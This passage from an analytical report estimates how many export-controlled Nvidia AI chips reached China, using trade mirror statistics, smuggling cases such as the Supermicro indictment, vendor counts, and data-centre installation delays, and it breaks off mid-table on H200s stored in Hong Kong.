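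Roughly 90% of Hong Kong's exports are re-exports, so the double counting that comes from its separate customs status can be large. Suppose that a Hong Kong trader buys a server from Taiwan for $300,000 and sells it to a mainland company for $330,000. Leaving out freight, the records would be:

| Record | Partner country | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's exports | Hong Kong | $300,000 |
| Hong Kong's imports | Taiwan | $300,000 |
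| Hong Kong's re-exports | Mainland China | $330,000 |
| Mainland China's imports, by origin | Taiwan | $330,000 |

An analyst who added the imports of Hong Kong and the mainland would get $630,000 for one server. Looking only at imports from Taiwan would not help, because both territories name Taiwan. The remedy is to subtract Hong Kong's re-exports to the mainland:

**combined imports = Hong Kong's imports + mainland imports − Hong Kong's re-exports to the mainland**

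This gives $300,000, the server's price when it first entered either territory. The calculation also has to remove any trade from the mainland to Hong Kong.

Ignoring Hong Kong would avoid the double count but would miss goods that stay there. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report of about 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong, which mainland import statistics would not include. Not everything that leaves Hong Kong goes to the mainland, either. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* describes Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia from Hong Kong warehouses, though their advertisements are weak evidence that they delivered any chips.

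Hong Kong's trade figures are hard to reconcile with those of its partners, and not only for computers. *Non-EU asymmetries report 2017 2019*, a British government comparison, found that the two sets of figures differed by $387 billion in 2019, the largest gap among Britain's 20 main trading partners outside the EU.

### How mirror statistics work

Mirror statistics compare one country's recorded imports with its partner's recorded exports of the same goods:

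**mirror gap = importer's recorded imports − exporter's recorded exports**

Two countries' records of the same trade normally differ somewhat. Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value of goods, while exporting countries leave them out. Goods may leave in December and arrive in January, so the two countries record them in different years. The countries may also use different HS codes for the same machine, or different rules for free zones. Goods may also travel through a third country or territory.

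Indirect trade alone can produce a large gap between two countries' records. In 2016 Canada recorded $48.6 billion of imports from China, while China recorded only $27.3 billion of exports to Canada. The UN Statistics Division reports that $20.6 billion of Canada's Chinese-made imports came through another country, mostly the United States. That is nearly as large as the $21.3 billion gap, although China may have recorded some of these goods as exports to Canada because exporters knew and declared their final destination. Shipping delays accounted for an estimated $234 million of the gap.

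The OECD publishes a database that tries to remove such mismatches. It adjusts for freight costs and misclassified goods, assigns re-exports to the countries that produced the goods, and balances the exporter's and importer's figures into one. Where a country reports no re-exports, the OECD infers them from the pattern of gaps among three countries. The balanced figures are useful for measuring ordinary trade but risky for studying diversion. If exporters have concealed where servers are going, balancing may erase the mismatch, which is the evidence of diversion.

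### The Malaysia–China gap

*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) applied this method to the server trade between Malaysia and China. For 2024–25, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference is 84% of the Chinese figure.

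Smuggling could plausibly leave this pattern. An exporter who sends restricted chips to China may want to hide the destination from Malaysian or American officials. The Chinese buyer has less reason to hide the import, because American export controls don't make it illegal under Chinese law. Chinese import records would then be much more complete than the exporting country's records of the same trade.

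Other causes would also raise China's figure above Malaysia's, while some would do the opposite:

| Cause | Whose figure it raises | Could it explain most of the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Freight and insurance | China's | No |
| Shipping delays | Either | No |
| Different codes for the same goods | Either | Possibly |
| Taiwanese servers that Malaysia openly re-exports to China | Malaysia's | No |
| Malaysian-made servers sold through Hong Kong | China's | Possibly |
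| Servers whose exporters hid the Chinese destination | China's | Possibly, if China recorded them as Malaysian |

Freight adds far too little to the price of AI servers to explain the mismatch, because the servers are worth thousands of dollars per kilogram. Even a 10% addition would raise Malaysia's figure only from $0.6 billion to $0.66 billion.

Shipping delays also explain little of the mismatch. China's imports averaged about $160 million a month over the two years, so a one-month lag would move roughly that amount into or out of the period. If trade was growing, the lag would make Malaysia's total larger than China's, because more goods would have been in transit at the end of 2025 than at the end of 2023.

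Inconsistent classification is a more serious possible explanation, as the disagreement between Taiwanese and American records suggests. If Malaysian exporters declared machines as computer parts and Chinese importers declared them as servers, the records would show a gap in servers even if no trade were missing. Comparing the Malaysian and Chinese totals across de Soyres and colleagues' three codes would show how much of the $3.2 billion gap remains.

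Re-export through Hong Kong is the rival explanation that deserves the most attention. If a Malaysian factory sells servers to a Hong Kong trader who resells them on the mainland, Malaysia correctly records exports to Hong Kong and China correctly records imports of Malaysian origin. Without any false declaration, the whole value appears as a gap between Malaysia's recorded exports to China and China's recorded imports from Malaysia.

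Malaysia's server factories could have supplied the $3.2 billion of goods. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains* reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn began mass production of server racks in Johor in 2023. The American company Supermicro began shipping from new capacity there in late 2024, with a monthly output of up to 5,000 racks. If an ordinary rack holds 20 servers at $10,000 each, $3.2 billion would buy 16,000 racks, a little over three months of Supermicro's maximum output. This capacity does not show that the factories did supply the goods, because most of their customers may be elsewhere.

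Indirect trade would explain the entire gap, though, only if about 84% of the Malaysian servers that China recorded had left Malaysia with another declared destination. In Canada's trade with China, about 42% of the goods came through a third country. Hong Kong's role in the electronics trade makes a higher share plausible for servers, but the Canadian case doesn't show that indirect trade normally reaches 84%.

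If the innocent explanation is right, Hong Kong's statistics should show at least $3.2 billion of Malaysian-made servers arriving in 2024–25 and going on to the mainland, allowing for differences in price and timing. If China's figures by country of consignment also list about $3.8 billion under Malaysia, most of the servers did not come through a Hong Kong trader, and the innocent explanation becomes much weaker.

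Even if Hong Kong's records showed that the servers arrived there as declared, the exporter could still have broken US law, because its licence requirements for restricted accelerators cover Hong Kong as well as the mainland. Someone could also give Malaysian customs a false destination for servers that contain no restricted chips. Estimating the number of smuggled accelerators from the gap therefore requires evidence of what the machines contained as well as where they went.

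If the entire $3.2 billion gap represented smuggled AI servers, it would amount to about 85,000 GPUs at $300,000 for an eight-GPU H100 server. At $400,000 for an eight-GPU B200 server, it would be 64,000 GPUs, equal to about 145,000 H100e. In H100e, these totals are 13% and 22% of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling into China through 2025. Adding them to that estimate would risk double counting, because it is meant to include chips that came through Malaysia. The counts would be lower if Chinese buyers paid a premium for restricted hardware.

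However, the gap isn't an upper limit on diversion through Malaysia. A Taiwanese-built server that went through Malaysia to China with its origin correctly declared would appear in China's imports from Taiwan, so the Malaysia–China comparison would miss it. The $3 billion can therefore fairly be called "consistent with" smuggling, but the evidence is too weak to include the figure in a stock estimate as a measured flow.

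### What shipment records add

Records of individual shipments can fill some gaps in the totals because they may name the chip, the sender and the recipient. A September 2026 study by C4ADS covers 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs from 2023 to 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 per shipment, which is slightly less than the price of one eight-GPU H100 server. At $27,000 per GPU, the 50 shipments would amount to about 500 H100s.

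An earlier study, All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), found even less. It identified six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060, to two Chinese companies. The two studies cover some of the same routes and years, so adding their results could count some shipments twice.

The $13.4 million that C4ADS counted is about 0.4% of the Malaysia–China gap, even though it also covers routes through Vietnam and India and an extra year. This small share doesn't show that most of the gap has an innocent explanation, because C4ADS counted only chips explicitly named in the available documents. A shipment described as "servers" would be left out even if it contained such chips. C4ADS says that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

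An analyst also cannot scale the sample up to a total, because there is no way to tell from the shipment records what fraction of the diverted chips C4ADS found. If it found 10% by value, the total would be $134 million, and if it found 1%, the total would be $1.34 billion. Countries also differ in how much shipment data they make available, so the routes that researchers find may be the best documented ones rather than the busiest.

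Restricted chips may also reach China without creating a mirror gap, because a shipment whose destination is declared openly can leave matching records in both countries. The C4ADS shipments appear in trade data as exports to Hong Kong or China, which suggests that at least some exporters declared those destinations openly. A gap may also appear when no restricted chips are involved.

Particular machines are still difficult to follow because trade records rarely include serial numbers. In work for a *New York Times* investigation, C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips. The company also exported similar hardware, but it is unclear whether these were the same servers.

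Purchase records inside China can confirm that restricted chips reached buyers there. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. Purchase records are better evidence that a buyer obtained a chip than a shipment record from Vietnam is. But they don't necessarily show when the chip entered China, so it could have arrived years earlier and already be counted in an estimate of the stock.

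Shipment records may be most useful for interpreting the totals. Records of a few dozen clearly identified AI servers would show which codes and destinations exporters typically declare. An analyst could then look for the missing Malaysian trade under those codes, instead of assuming that both trading partners classify the same goods as servers.

### Malaysia's permit rule

On July 14, 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring permits for high-performance AI chips of US origin to leave the country, which created a new kind of record. Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025) reports that companies must notify the ministry at least 30 days before a shipment, and must also tell it if they know or have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone will misuse the goods.

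Malaysia's permit rule covers transit and transshipment as well as exports, according to TrendForce. Permit records could therefore include goods in transit that ordinary trade statistics leave out, such as an AI server that spent two days at Kuala Lumpur's airport and was never counted as a Malaysian import.

Two seizures in 2026 show the kind of goods involved. In one, in June, Malaysian customs officers found 72 servers with advanced AI chips in Kuala Lumpur airport's free trade zone, as The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) reports. The paperwork described the servers as computer components. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) adds that the servers were bound for another destination in Asia and needed a permit. The chips were worth 52.9 million ringgit (about $13 million), nearly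 as much as all 50 shipments in the C4ADS study combined.

In October, Malaysia announced that it had intercepted another $12.2 million of servers in transit between two Asian countries, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Two seizures can't establish how much gets through, but they show that false descriptions are a source of error in the trade data, since exports like these would have been recorded under the wrong code, if at all.

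An approved permit, like a US export licence, doesn't prove that the goods moved, and people who smuggle chips are unlikely to apply for one. Permit records could also be hard to match with customs data because of the phrase "US origin". Nvidia designs its GPUs in the United States, but customs may list Taiwan as the origin of the chip or server.

The rule offers a test of the explanations for the Malaysia–China gap. Ordinary servers don't need the permit, so legal sales of them through Hong Kong should have continued much as before. A sharp change in the monthly gap after July 2025 would therefore support the view that restricted chips caused much of it. The two-year totals can't show such a change. Even in monthly data, a narrower gap could mean either that diversion had fallen or that exporters had started declaring China as the destination.

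Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, so its permits record only the chips that leave. The US licensing rules of November 2026 partly fill this gap, because BIS will now receive licence applications or reports for many new shipments to Malaysia. If the two governments compared their records, they could estimate how many of the newly delivered chips should still be in the country. The estimate would exclude chips that arrived before the US rules.

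### Malaysia's and Singapore's accounts

Malaysian officials have not accepted that the country is a major route for restricted chips. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said in November 2026 that there was no indication that Megaspeed, the Singapore-based Nvidia customer under American scrutiny, had moved chips out of Malaysia. He also said that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request, but that Malaysia would cooperate. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that the trade ministry was nevertheless checking with customs whether chips brought into the country had left and, if so, whether legally. The ministry denied having cleared Megaspeed.

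Malaysia also has a legitimate use for a large number of imported accelerators. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Until the November rules, Chinese customers could usually rent that capacity without a US licence, and the chips stayed in Malaysia. This is a good reason not to treat Malaysia's rising imports from Taiwan as evidence of smuggling, but it doesn't explain the $3.8 billion of servers that China recorded as arriving.

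The Malaysian government has since moved closer to the American position. On November 18 it said that data centres must comply with US rules on AI chips (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). But Teoh notes that Malaysian regulations don't require data centres to disclose their end users, so the authorities may know that a server is in Johor but not who is using it.

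Fortune reported in March 2025 that Singapore's government, like Nvidia, says few of the products billed there are delivered there. This is a weaker defence against the charge that companies in Singapore arranged diversion elsewhere, because Singapore's customs statistics would not include goods those companies bought and sold without bringing them into the country.

Singapore has charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about the end users in transactions worth around $390 million. In November 2026 its authorities said they had "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts in a 2025 investigation of several companies, including Megaspeed. Each country's investigators can see company names and declarations that the published totals omit, but they need to share those files to match a departure from one country with an arrival in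 another.

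## Smuggling cases and estimates of what they miss

The accuracy of customs declarations and licence applications depends on what traders choose to report. Most of the evidence on accelerators smuggled into China comes from prosecutors, customs officers and journalists looking for false reports. The details they find may range from an exact chip count to only a broker's first name, and nobody knows how many schemes have escaped notice.

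### What a case records

An indictment sets out what prosecutors say they can prove, which in chip cases is often conspiracy, an agreement to break the law that can be a crime even if no chip ever arrives. In early 2026, US prosecutors charged three people over chips intended for China by way of Thailand. MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026), a Justice Department announcement posted by a Maryland security centre, alleges that they "sought" millions of dollars' worth of chips. That wording is evidence of an attempt, but it doesn't show that any chips reached China, so analysts can't use it to add to their estimates of China's stock.

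A guilty plea is firmer evidence, particularly when the plea agreement includes a quantity, but few cases are this clear. For example, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling into China, lists 1,776 H100s for a company called Hao Global and cites a plea deal as evidence that they arrived.

| Evidence | What it records | What it adds to a stock estimate |
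|---|---|---|
| Indictment | Purchases and shipments that prosecutors allege | The chips said to have arrived, as an allegation |
| Guilty plea | Conduct that a defendant admits | A fairly firm number, if the agreement gives one |
| Seizure | Goods that officers stopped | Nothing in the destination country |
| Press investigation | Sellers' accounts, contracts, photographs, inventories | A rough volume that no court has tested |

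Journalists can report on parts of the trade that no court has examined, but their numbers are often uncertain. Epoch AI's list includes 2,400 chips from a broker known as William and 4,800 from one known as Mike. Brokers have reasons to exaggerate, and two of them may be describing the same servers.

### The Supermicro case

The largest indictment so far concerns servers from an American manufacturer, widely believed to be Supermicro. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, and two associates, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun, with conspiring to send AI servers to China without licences. Supermicro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

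Most reports of the case give a value of $2.5 billion. According to the prosecutors' announcement, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), this is roughly what an unnamed company in Southeast Asia paid for servers in 2024 and 2025, allegedly at the defendants' direction. The announcement values deliveries to China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million of servers allegedly went there. A passage of the indictment that Epoch AI quotes also alleges that "most" of the servers ended up in China, without giving an amount.

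Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 GPUs, half of them B200s. Applying the same ratio to the smaller amounts gives:

| Reading of the allegations | Value | GPUs | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only deliveries with a stated value | $0.51 billion | 16,000 | 29,000 |
| Half of all purchases | $1.25 billion | 40,000 | 70,000 |
| All purchases | $2.5 billion | 80,000 | 141,000 |

The same case can therefore add between 29,000 and 141,000 H100e to an estimate of China's stock. The figure in the first row may be somewhat low, because B200s seem to have entered the scheme around April 2025 and could have made up more than half of the GPUs in those weeks.

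Many of the servers went from American factories through Taiwan to the Southeast Asian buyer, so an analyst who adds them to China's total should also subtract them from the total for the buyer's country.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8, 2026. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw's trial had moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the first charges. On December 8, prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei Shao, and alleged that some of the servers went to China on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*).

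Sun's plea is strong evidence that a scheme existed. But no trial has yet tested how many servers reached China, and a conspiracy conviction wouldn't require a jury to determine the number.

### Servers declared as components in Malaysia

In the two Malaysian seizures of 2026, officers could count physical goods, which is rare in this field. The June shipment contained 72 servers declared as computer components and was worth about $13 million. According to Fortune, the October shipment was worth $12.2 million but contained only 30 servers, declared as electric components. Officials linked the October shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including the one in June.

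The average value per server was about $180,000 in June and $407,000 in October. October's figure is close to the $400,000 assumed earlier for an eight-GPU B200 server, while June's suggests cheaper or fewer accelerators. At $300,000 to $400,000 for eight GPUs, the two shipments together would contain roughly 500 to 670 GPUs, or at most about 1,100 H100e. That is less than 0.2% of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers had moved into China by the end of 2025.

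These chips don't belong in an estimate of China's stock, because officers intercepted them on the way. Epoch AI also excludes smuggling attempts that it knows failed.

The false descriptions also distort the trade data for shipments that get through. A server declared as a computer part appears under 8473.30 instead of 8471.50. De Soyres and colleagues' three-code total would still include it, but the figure for servers would be too low. A server declared as an electric component could fall under chapter 85, outside all three codes, and an analyst looking for AI equipment would miss it.

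A false description by the exporter alone could contribute to a mirror gap like the one Juniewicz found between China and Malaysia. But if the importer uses the same false description, the two countries' records will agree and neither will show a server.

### From alleged diversions to a total

Epoch AI collected a dozen alleged diversions from indictments and press reports, covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, through 2025. The Supermicro case (141,000 H100e) and the Megaspeed case (111,000 H100e) account for almost 90% of the computing power. Epoch AI believed in April that Megaspeed and the buyer in the Supermicro indictment were different companies. Prosecutors have now connected the two cases, so anyone revising the list would need to check whether any servers appear in both.

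The 282,000 figure could be too high because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI assumes that reports are about 80% accurate, with a 90% range of 61–94%. It also assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers arrived, and that between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips did. Taking the middle of each arrival range, counting the smaller cases in full, and multiplying the total by 80% leaves about 153,000 H100e, slightly over half of the original figure.

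The other adjustment is for smuggling that nobody has found. A simplified version of the whole calculation is:

**smuggled total = alleged diversions × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected**

If half of the alleged chips arrived and investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling:

282,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 560,000 H100e

The detection rate has by far the greatest effect on the answer:

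| Share of smuggling detected | Estimated total, H100e |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 million |
| 25% | 560,000 |
| 60% | 240,000 |
| 80% | 180,000 |

Epoch AI uses a median detection rate of about 25%, but its report gives the range as 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in a footnote. In the simplified calculation, using the footnote's range raises the low end of the estimate from 180,000 to 240,000 and leaves the high end unchanged. The difference is small next to the eightfold spread, but the inconsistency should be resolved before anyone relies on the lower bound.

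Epoch AI's 25% detection rate is a judgment influenced by estimates that authorities detect 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud, not a measurement of chip smuggling. Epoch AI expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments. The Supermicro case fits this argument, since a single investigation uncovered two years of purchases. But selling servers leaves different evidence from hiding income, and there is no obvious way to tell whether the right figure is 15% or 50%.

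Applying one detection rate to so few cases also makes the estimate sensitive to a single large discovery. If investigators had never found the Supermicro scheme, the list would contain 141,000 H100e instead of 282,000, and the simplified sum would give about 280,000, even though the amount of smuggling would have been the same. An analyst who keeps the detection rate fixed will raise the estimate whenever investigators uncover more smuggling, although a big discovery might equally suggest that less remains hidden.

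ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100e to 312,000 after the Supermicro charges. The update was reasonable, but its size shows how much these estimates depend on when prosecutors unseal a case. Investigations that began in 2025 may still be secret, so the detected share for that year could keep rising.

Statisticians sometimes estimate the size of a hidden population by comparing two independent lists. If prosecutors knew of 10 schemes, journalists knew of 12, and six were on both lists, the estimated total would be 10 × 12 ÷ 6 = 20 schemes. For chip smuggling, the lists are unlikely to be independent, because journalists report on indictments and press reports can prompt investigations. The method would also estimate the number of schemes rather than chips, and one scheme may involve a thousand times as many chips as another.

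### Counting sellers in China

Epoch AI's second estimate starts from the vendors in China. Selling an export-controlled chip is not illegal there, so vendors advertise and journalists can contact them. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on more than 70 distributors and made contact with 25. A month later the *New York Times* found almost 100 shops claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11. One vendor described orders of 200 to 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

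Grunewald and Fist, in a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips that each sells. Epoch AI follows them closely for 2024, with 38 to 150 vendors selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year each. The middle of each range on a logarithmic scale is about 75 vendors and 1,565 chips:

75 × 1,565 ≈ 117,000 chips

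Some buyers presumably arrange their own smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that 82% of the smuggled chips go through vendors, which raises the total to about 143,000. This calculation simplifies Epoch AI's simulation, in which vendors differ from each other but tend to have good and bad years together.

The ranges are so wide that combining their low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips, while combining their high ends gives 1.8 million. The number of vendors is even less certain for 2025, from 20 to 200, because fewer press reports gave a count. Epoch AI also allows for much larger vendors between April and July 2025, after the United States had restricted the H20. The *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion of chips were smuggled in that period, including almost $400 million through a single vendor, Gate of the Era.

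It is hard to say whether this method is more likely to overcount or undercount. It could overcount because a shop that claims to sell H100s may not have any, and a chip that passes from a wholesaler to a smaller dealer could appear in both vendors' volumes. It could also undercount, because the biggest vendors may have no need to advertise.

### How the blend reaches 660,000

The two methods overlap a good deal:

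| Method | Median, H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged diversions | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Vendors in China | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Blend | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

Epoch AI gives more weight to the diversion estimate, since some of the indictments contain specific quantities. Although that estimate has the lower median, the combined estimate is above 615,000, the midpoint between the two medians. This is because the simulation averages one random draw from each method, and both distributions have a long tail of very large values. A very large draw from one method raises the average even when the draw from the other is ordinary.

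Averaging also narrows the interval, because a very low draw from one method rarely coincides with a very low draw from the other. That would be justified if the methods' errors were independent, but the methods share some evidence. Five of the smaller cases appear in both lists, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the *Financial Times* report and the Supermicro indictment may cover some of the same servers. Using one method or the other in each simulation run, instead of their average, would have kept the median between 530,000 and 700,000 but widened the interval.

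The lower bound deserves particular caution. Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100e, but the interval for its diversion estimate, which makes up more than half of the blend, starts at 180,000. Epoch AI's confidence comes partly from combining the two methods, and it would weaken if both were wrong in the same direction.

The timing of deliveries is also a guess, because few cases show when the chips arrived. For 2024, Epoch AI divides its annual figure among quarters according to H100 production one quarter earlier, which puts 18% in the first quarter and 33% in the last. The quarterly figures are useful for drawing a curve, but they are not evidence that smuggling rose during that year.

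### Why the published estimates agree

CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a 90% range from roughly 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk took that figure as its starting point and ran its own simulation for 2025. The table uses Epoch AI's conversion of the CNAS figure into H100e:

| H100e | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | starts from CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
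| 2025 | not covered | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Through 2025 | not covered | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

ChinaTalk counts each of the 140,000 chips in 2024 as one H100e, but about a third of the chips in the CNAS estimate were A100s, which are much less powerful. Using 103,000 H100e for that year would reduce ChinaTalk's total from 452,000 to 415,000.

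The estimates differ less in number of chips than in computing power. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates 280,000 chips and ChinaTalk 216,000, a difference of 30%. In H100e the difference is 54%, because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips were Blackwells. This assumption has some support in the indictment and in the *Financial Times* report, which called the B200 the most sought-after model on the Chinese market.

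All of these medians fall within the other studies' ranges, but this is weak confirmation because the studies share sources. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure and Epoch AI its vendor numbers from CNAS, and both later studies adjusted their 2025 figures to fit the same indictment and newspaper report. If the real volume per vendor is half of what CNAS assumed, the error affects all three estimates.

Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, more recently estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. This estimate is not directly comparable with the others because it includes chips that never entered China.

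### Nvidia's position and the case for doubt

Nvidia's public position on smuggling has changed. In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips, and pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes (*The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026). At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, he said he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

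In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed that Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China, and that no company could stop smuggling alone. According to Oreskovic, he told the senators that leaks probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". These statements are compatible with either a small or a very large amount of smuggling, and the written testimony does not estimate the quantity.

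The quality of the evidence is a better reason to doubt the smuggling estimates than the weight of the servers. Freight companies move two-tonne machines every day, and an eight-GPU server is far lighter than a full rack. The $510 million of Supermicro deliveries and the Hao Global chips together come to about 31,000 H100e, less than 5% of Epoch AI's median. Much of the rest depends on assumptions about which other alleged chips arrived and how many were never noticed. Malaysian authorities investigated reports in 2025 that a Chinese company was using Nvidia servers in the country and found no evidence of illicit chip trading, according to The Straits Times.

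Even so, 31,000 is implausibly low as an estimate of the total. It would be right only if the Southeast Asian buyer kept most of its $2.5 billion of servers, although the indictment alleges that it could not store or use that many, and if investigators found nearly every other shipment. A total in the low hundreds of thousands is easier to defend, and would follow from a detection rate of 60% or more.

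Others think the published estimates are too low. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that data from their research firm, SemiAnalysis, show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to as many as 1.5 million GPUs, at 1,000 watts each. At the 1,472 watts per GPU implied by CoreWeave's disclosures, the total would be about one million. Either number is more than twice Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips. Part of the difference could be smuggling during 2026, which Epoch AI's estimate does not cover.

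Better data may eventually come from the chips themselves. Nvidia has deployed a system called Fleet Intelligence, which Huang said would help to identify where its chips are. If most legitimate operators used it, Nvidia could compare the chips it had sold with those that report a location, and analysts would no longer have to use a detection rate taken from tax evasion. The number of chips that never reported would be a rough upper limit on the number smuggled, although it would also include chips still in warehouses and those of customers who declined to take part.

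## From delivered chips to installed capacity

Delivered chips belong to the national stock, but they can wait months before they do any work.

### From the server maker to a running cluster

After Nvidia delivers a GPU, a server maker mounts it in a machine, tests the machine and ships it to the data centre or a warehouse. The operator can't install the racks until the building has cooling, a grid connection and usually backup generators. The last step is commissioning, in which engineers connect the racks, run test loads and replace faulty parts.

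Operators rarely publish dates for these steps, so the best evidence comes from watching individual sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to follow an AI campus in Inner Mongolia building by building. Building 1 was structurally complete in February 2025 and running by June 11, less than four months later. Building 4 lacked only some cooling towers on the same February date, but it still wasn't at full capacity in March 2026. Images show it running by May, almost 15 months after the February date.

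Installing the servers seems to be a fairly short part of the work. Epoch AI allows three months for it at Building 2, counted from the building's completion filing in September 2026. The buildings at Horinger take about two years from the start of the shell to full operation. The world's largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If a company times its orders well, its chips sit unused only during the fit-out, but if the building is late, it may have to store them for a year.

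A finished building may still have empty racks, so Epoch AI multiplies Horinger's capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding development zone. Assuming that every rack is in use would overstate the number of chips there by about a third.

### How many chips are waiting

Epoch AI tries to count chips that are "ready for installation or use", so its sales totals include chips in the queue. The size of the queue depends on how long installation takes and how fast the stock is growing. If the stock grows by a constant factor each year and every chip waits equally long:

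**share waiting = 1 − (yearly growth factor)^(−wait in years)**

World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, as Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The table compares that rate with a much slower one:

| Wait | Share waiting, 3.3-fold yearly growth | Share waiting, 1.3-fold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 18% | 4% |
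| 4 months | 33% | 8% |
| 6 months | 45% | 12% |

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, assume that Huawei chips are deployed four months after they are sold. If the same delay applied worldwide, about 6.6 million of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would not yet have been running. With a two-month delay, the figure would be 3.6 million.

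These figures are illustrative, because the four-month installation time is an assumption about one Chinese company and the big American cloud companies may be faster. But the difference between the two figures, 3 million H100e, is more than four times Epoch AI's median estimate of everything smuggled into China by then, so a small error in the installation time can affect an estimate of working capacity more than smuggling does.

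### The H200s in Hong Kong

The largest known group of idle accelerators is awaiting Chinese import approval. About 600,000 of Nvidia's H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November 2026, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). The United States had approved sales to ten Chinese firms, but Beijing had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland, apparently because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology.

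Beijing has allowed some chips into the country. One of Reuters' sources said that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months, and other sources said small quantities had arrived by indirect routes. In July, The Information reported that Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, to train models, and wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference.

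Some of the stockpile may not be meant for the mainland. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence is understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them must stay outside the mainland. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, Hong Kong can't power them. At the 1,472 watts per GPU implied by CoreWeave's disclosures, 600,000 H200s would need about 880 megawatts, more than 60% of Malaysia's data-centre capacity.

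An analyst could get very different numbers for the same chips:

| Record | What the analyst would be counting | Number of H200s |
|---|---|---|
| US export licences | The most that ten firms may buy | Up to 1 million, at 100,000 each |
| Nvidia's sales accounts | Chips delivered to Nvidia's immediate customers | About 600,000, plus those already on the mainland, unless Nvidia still owns some |
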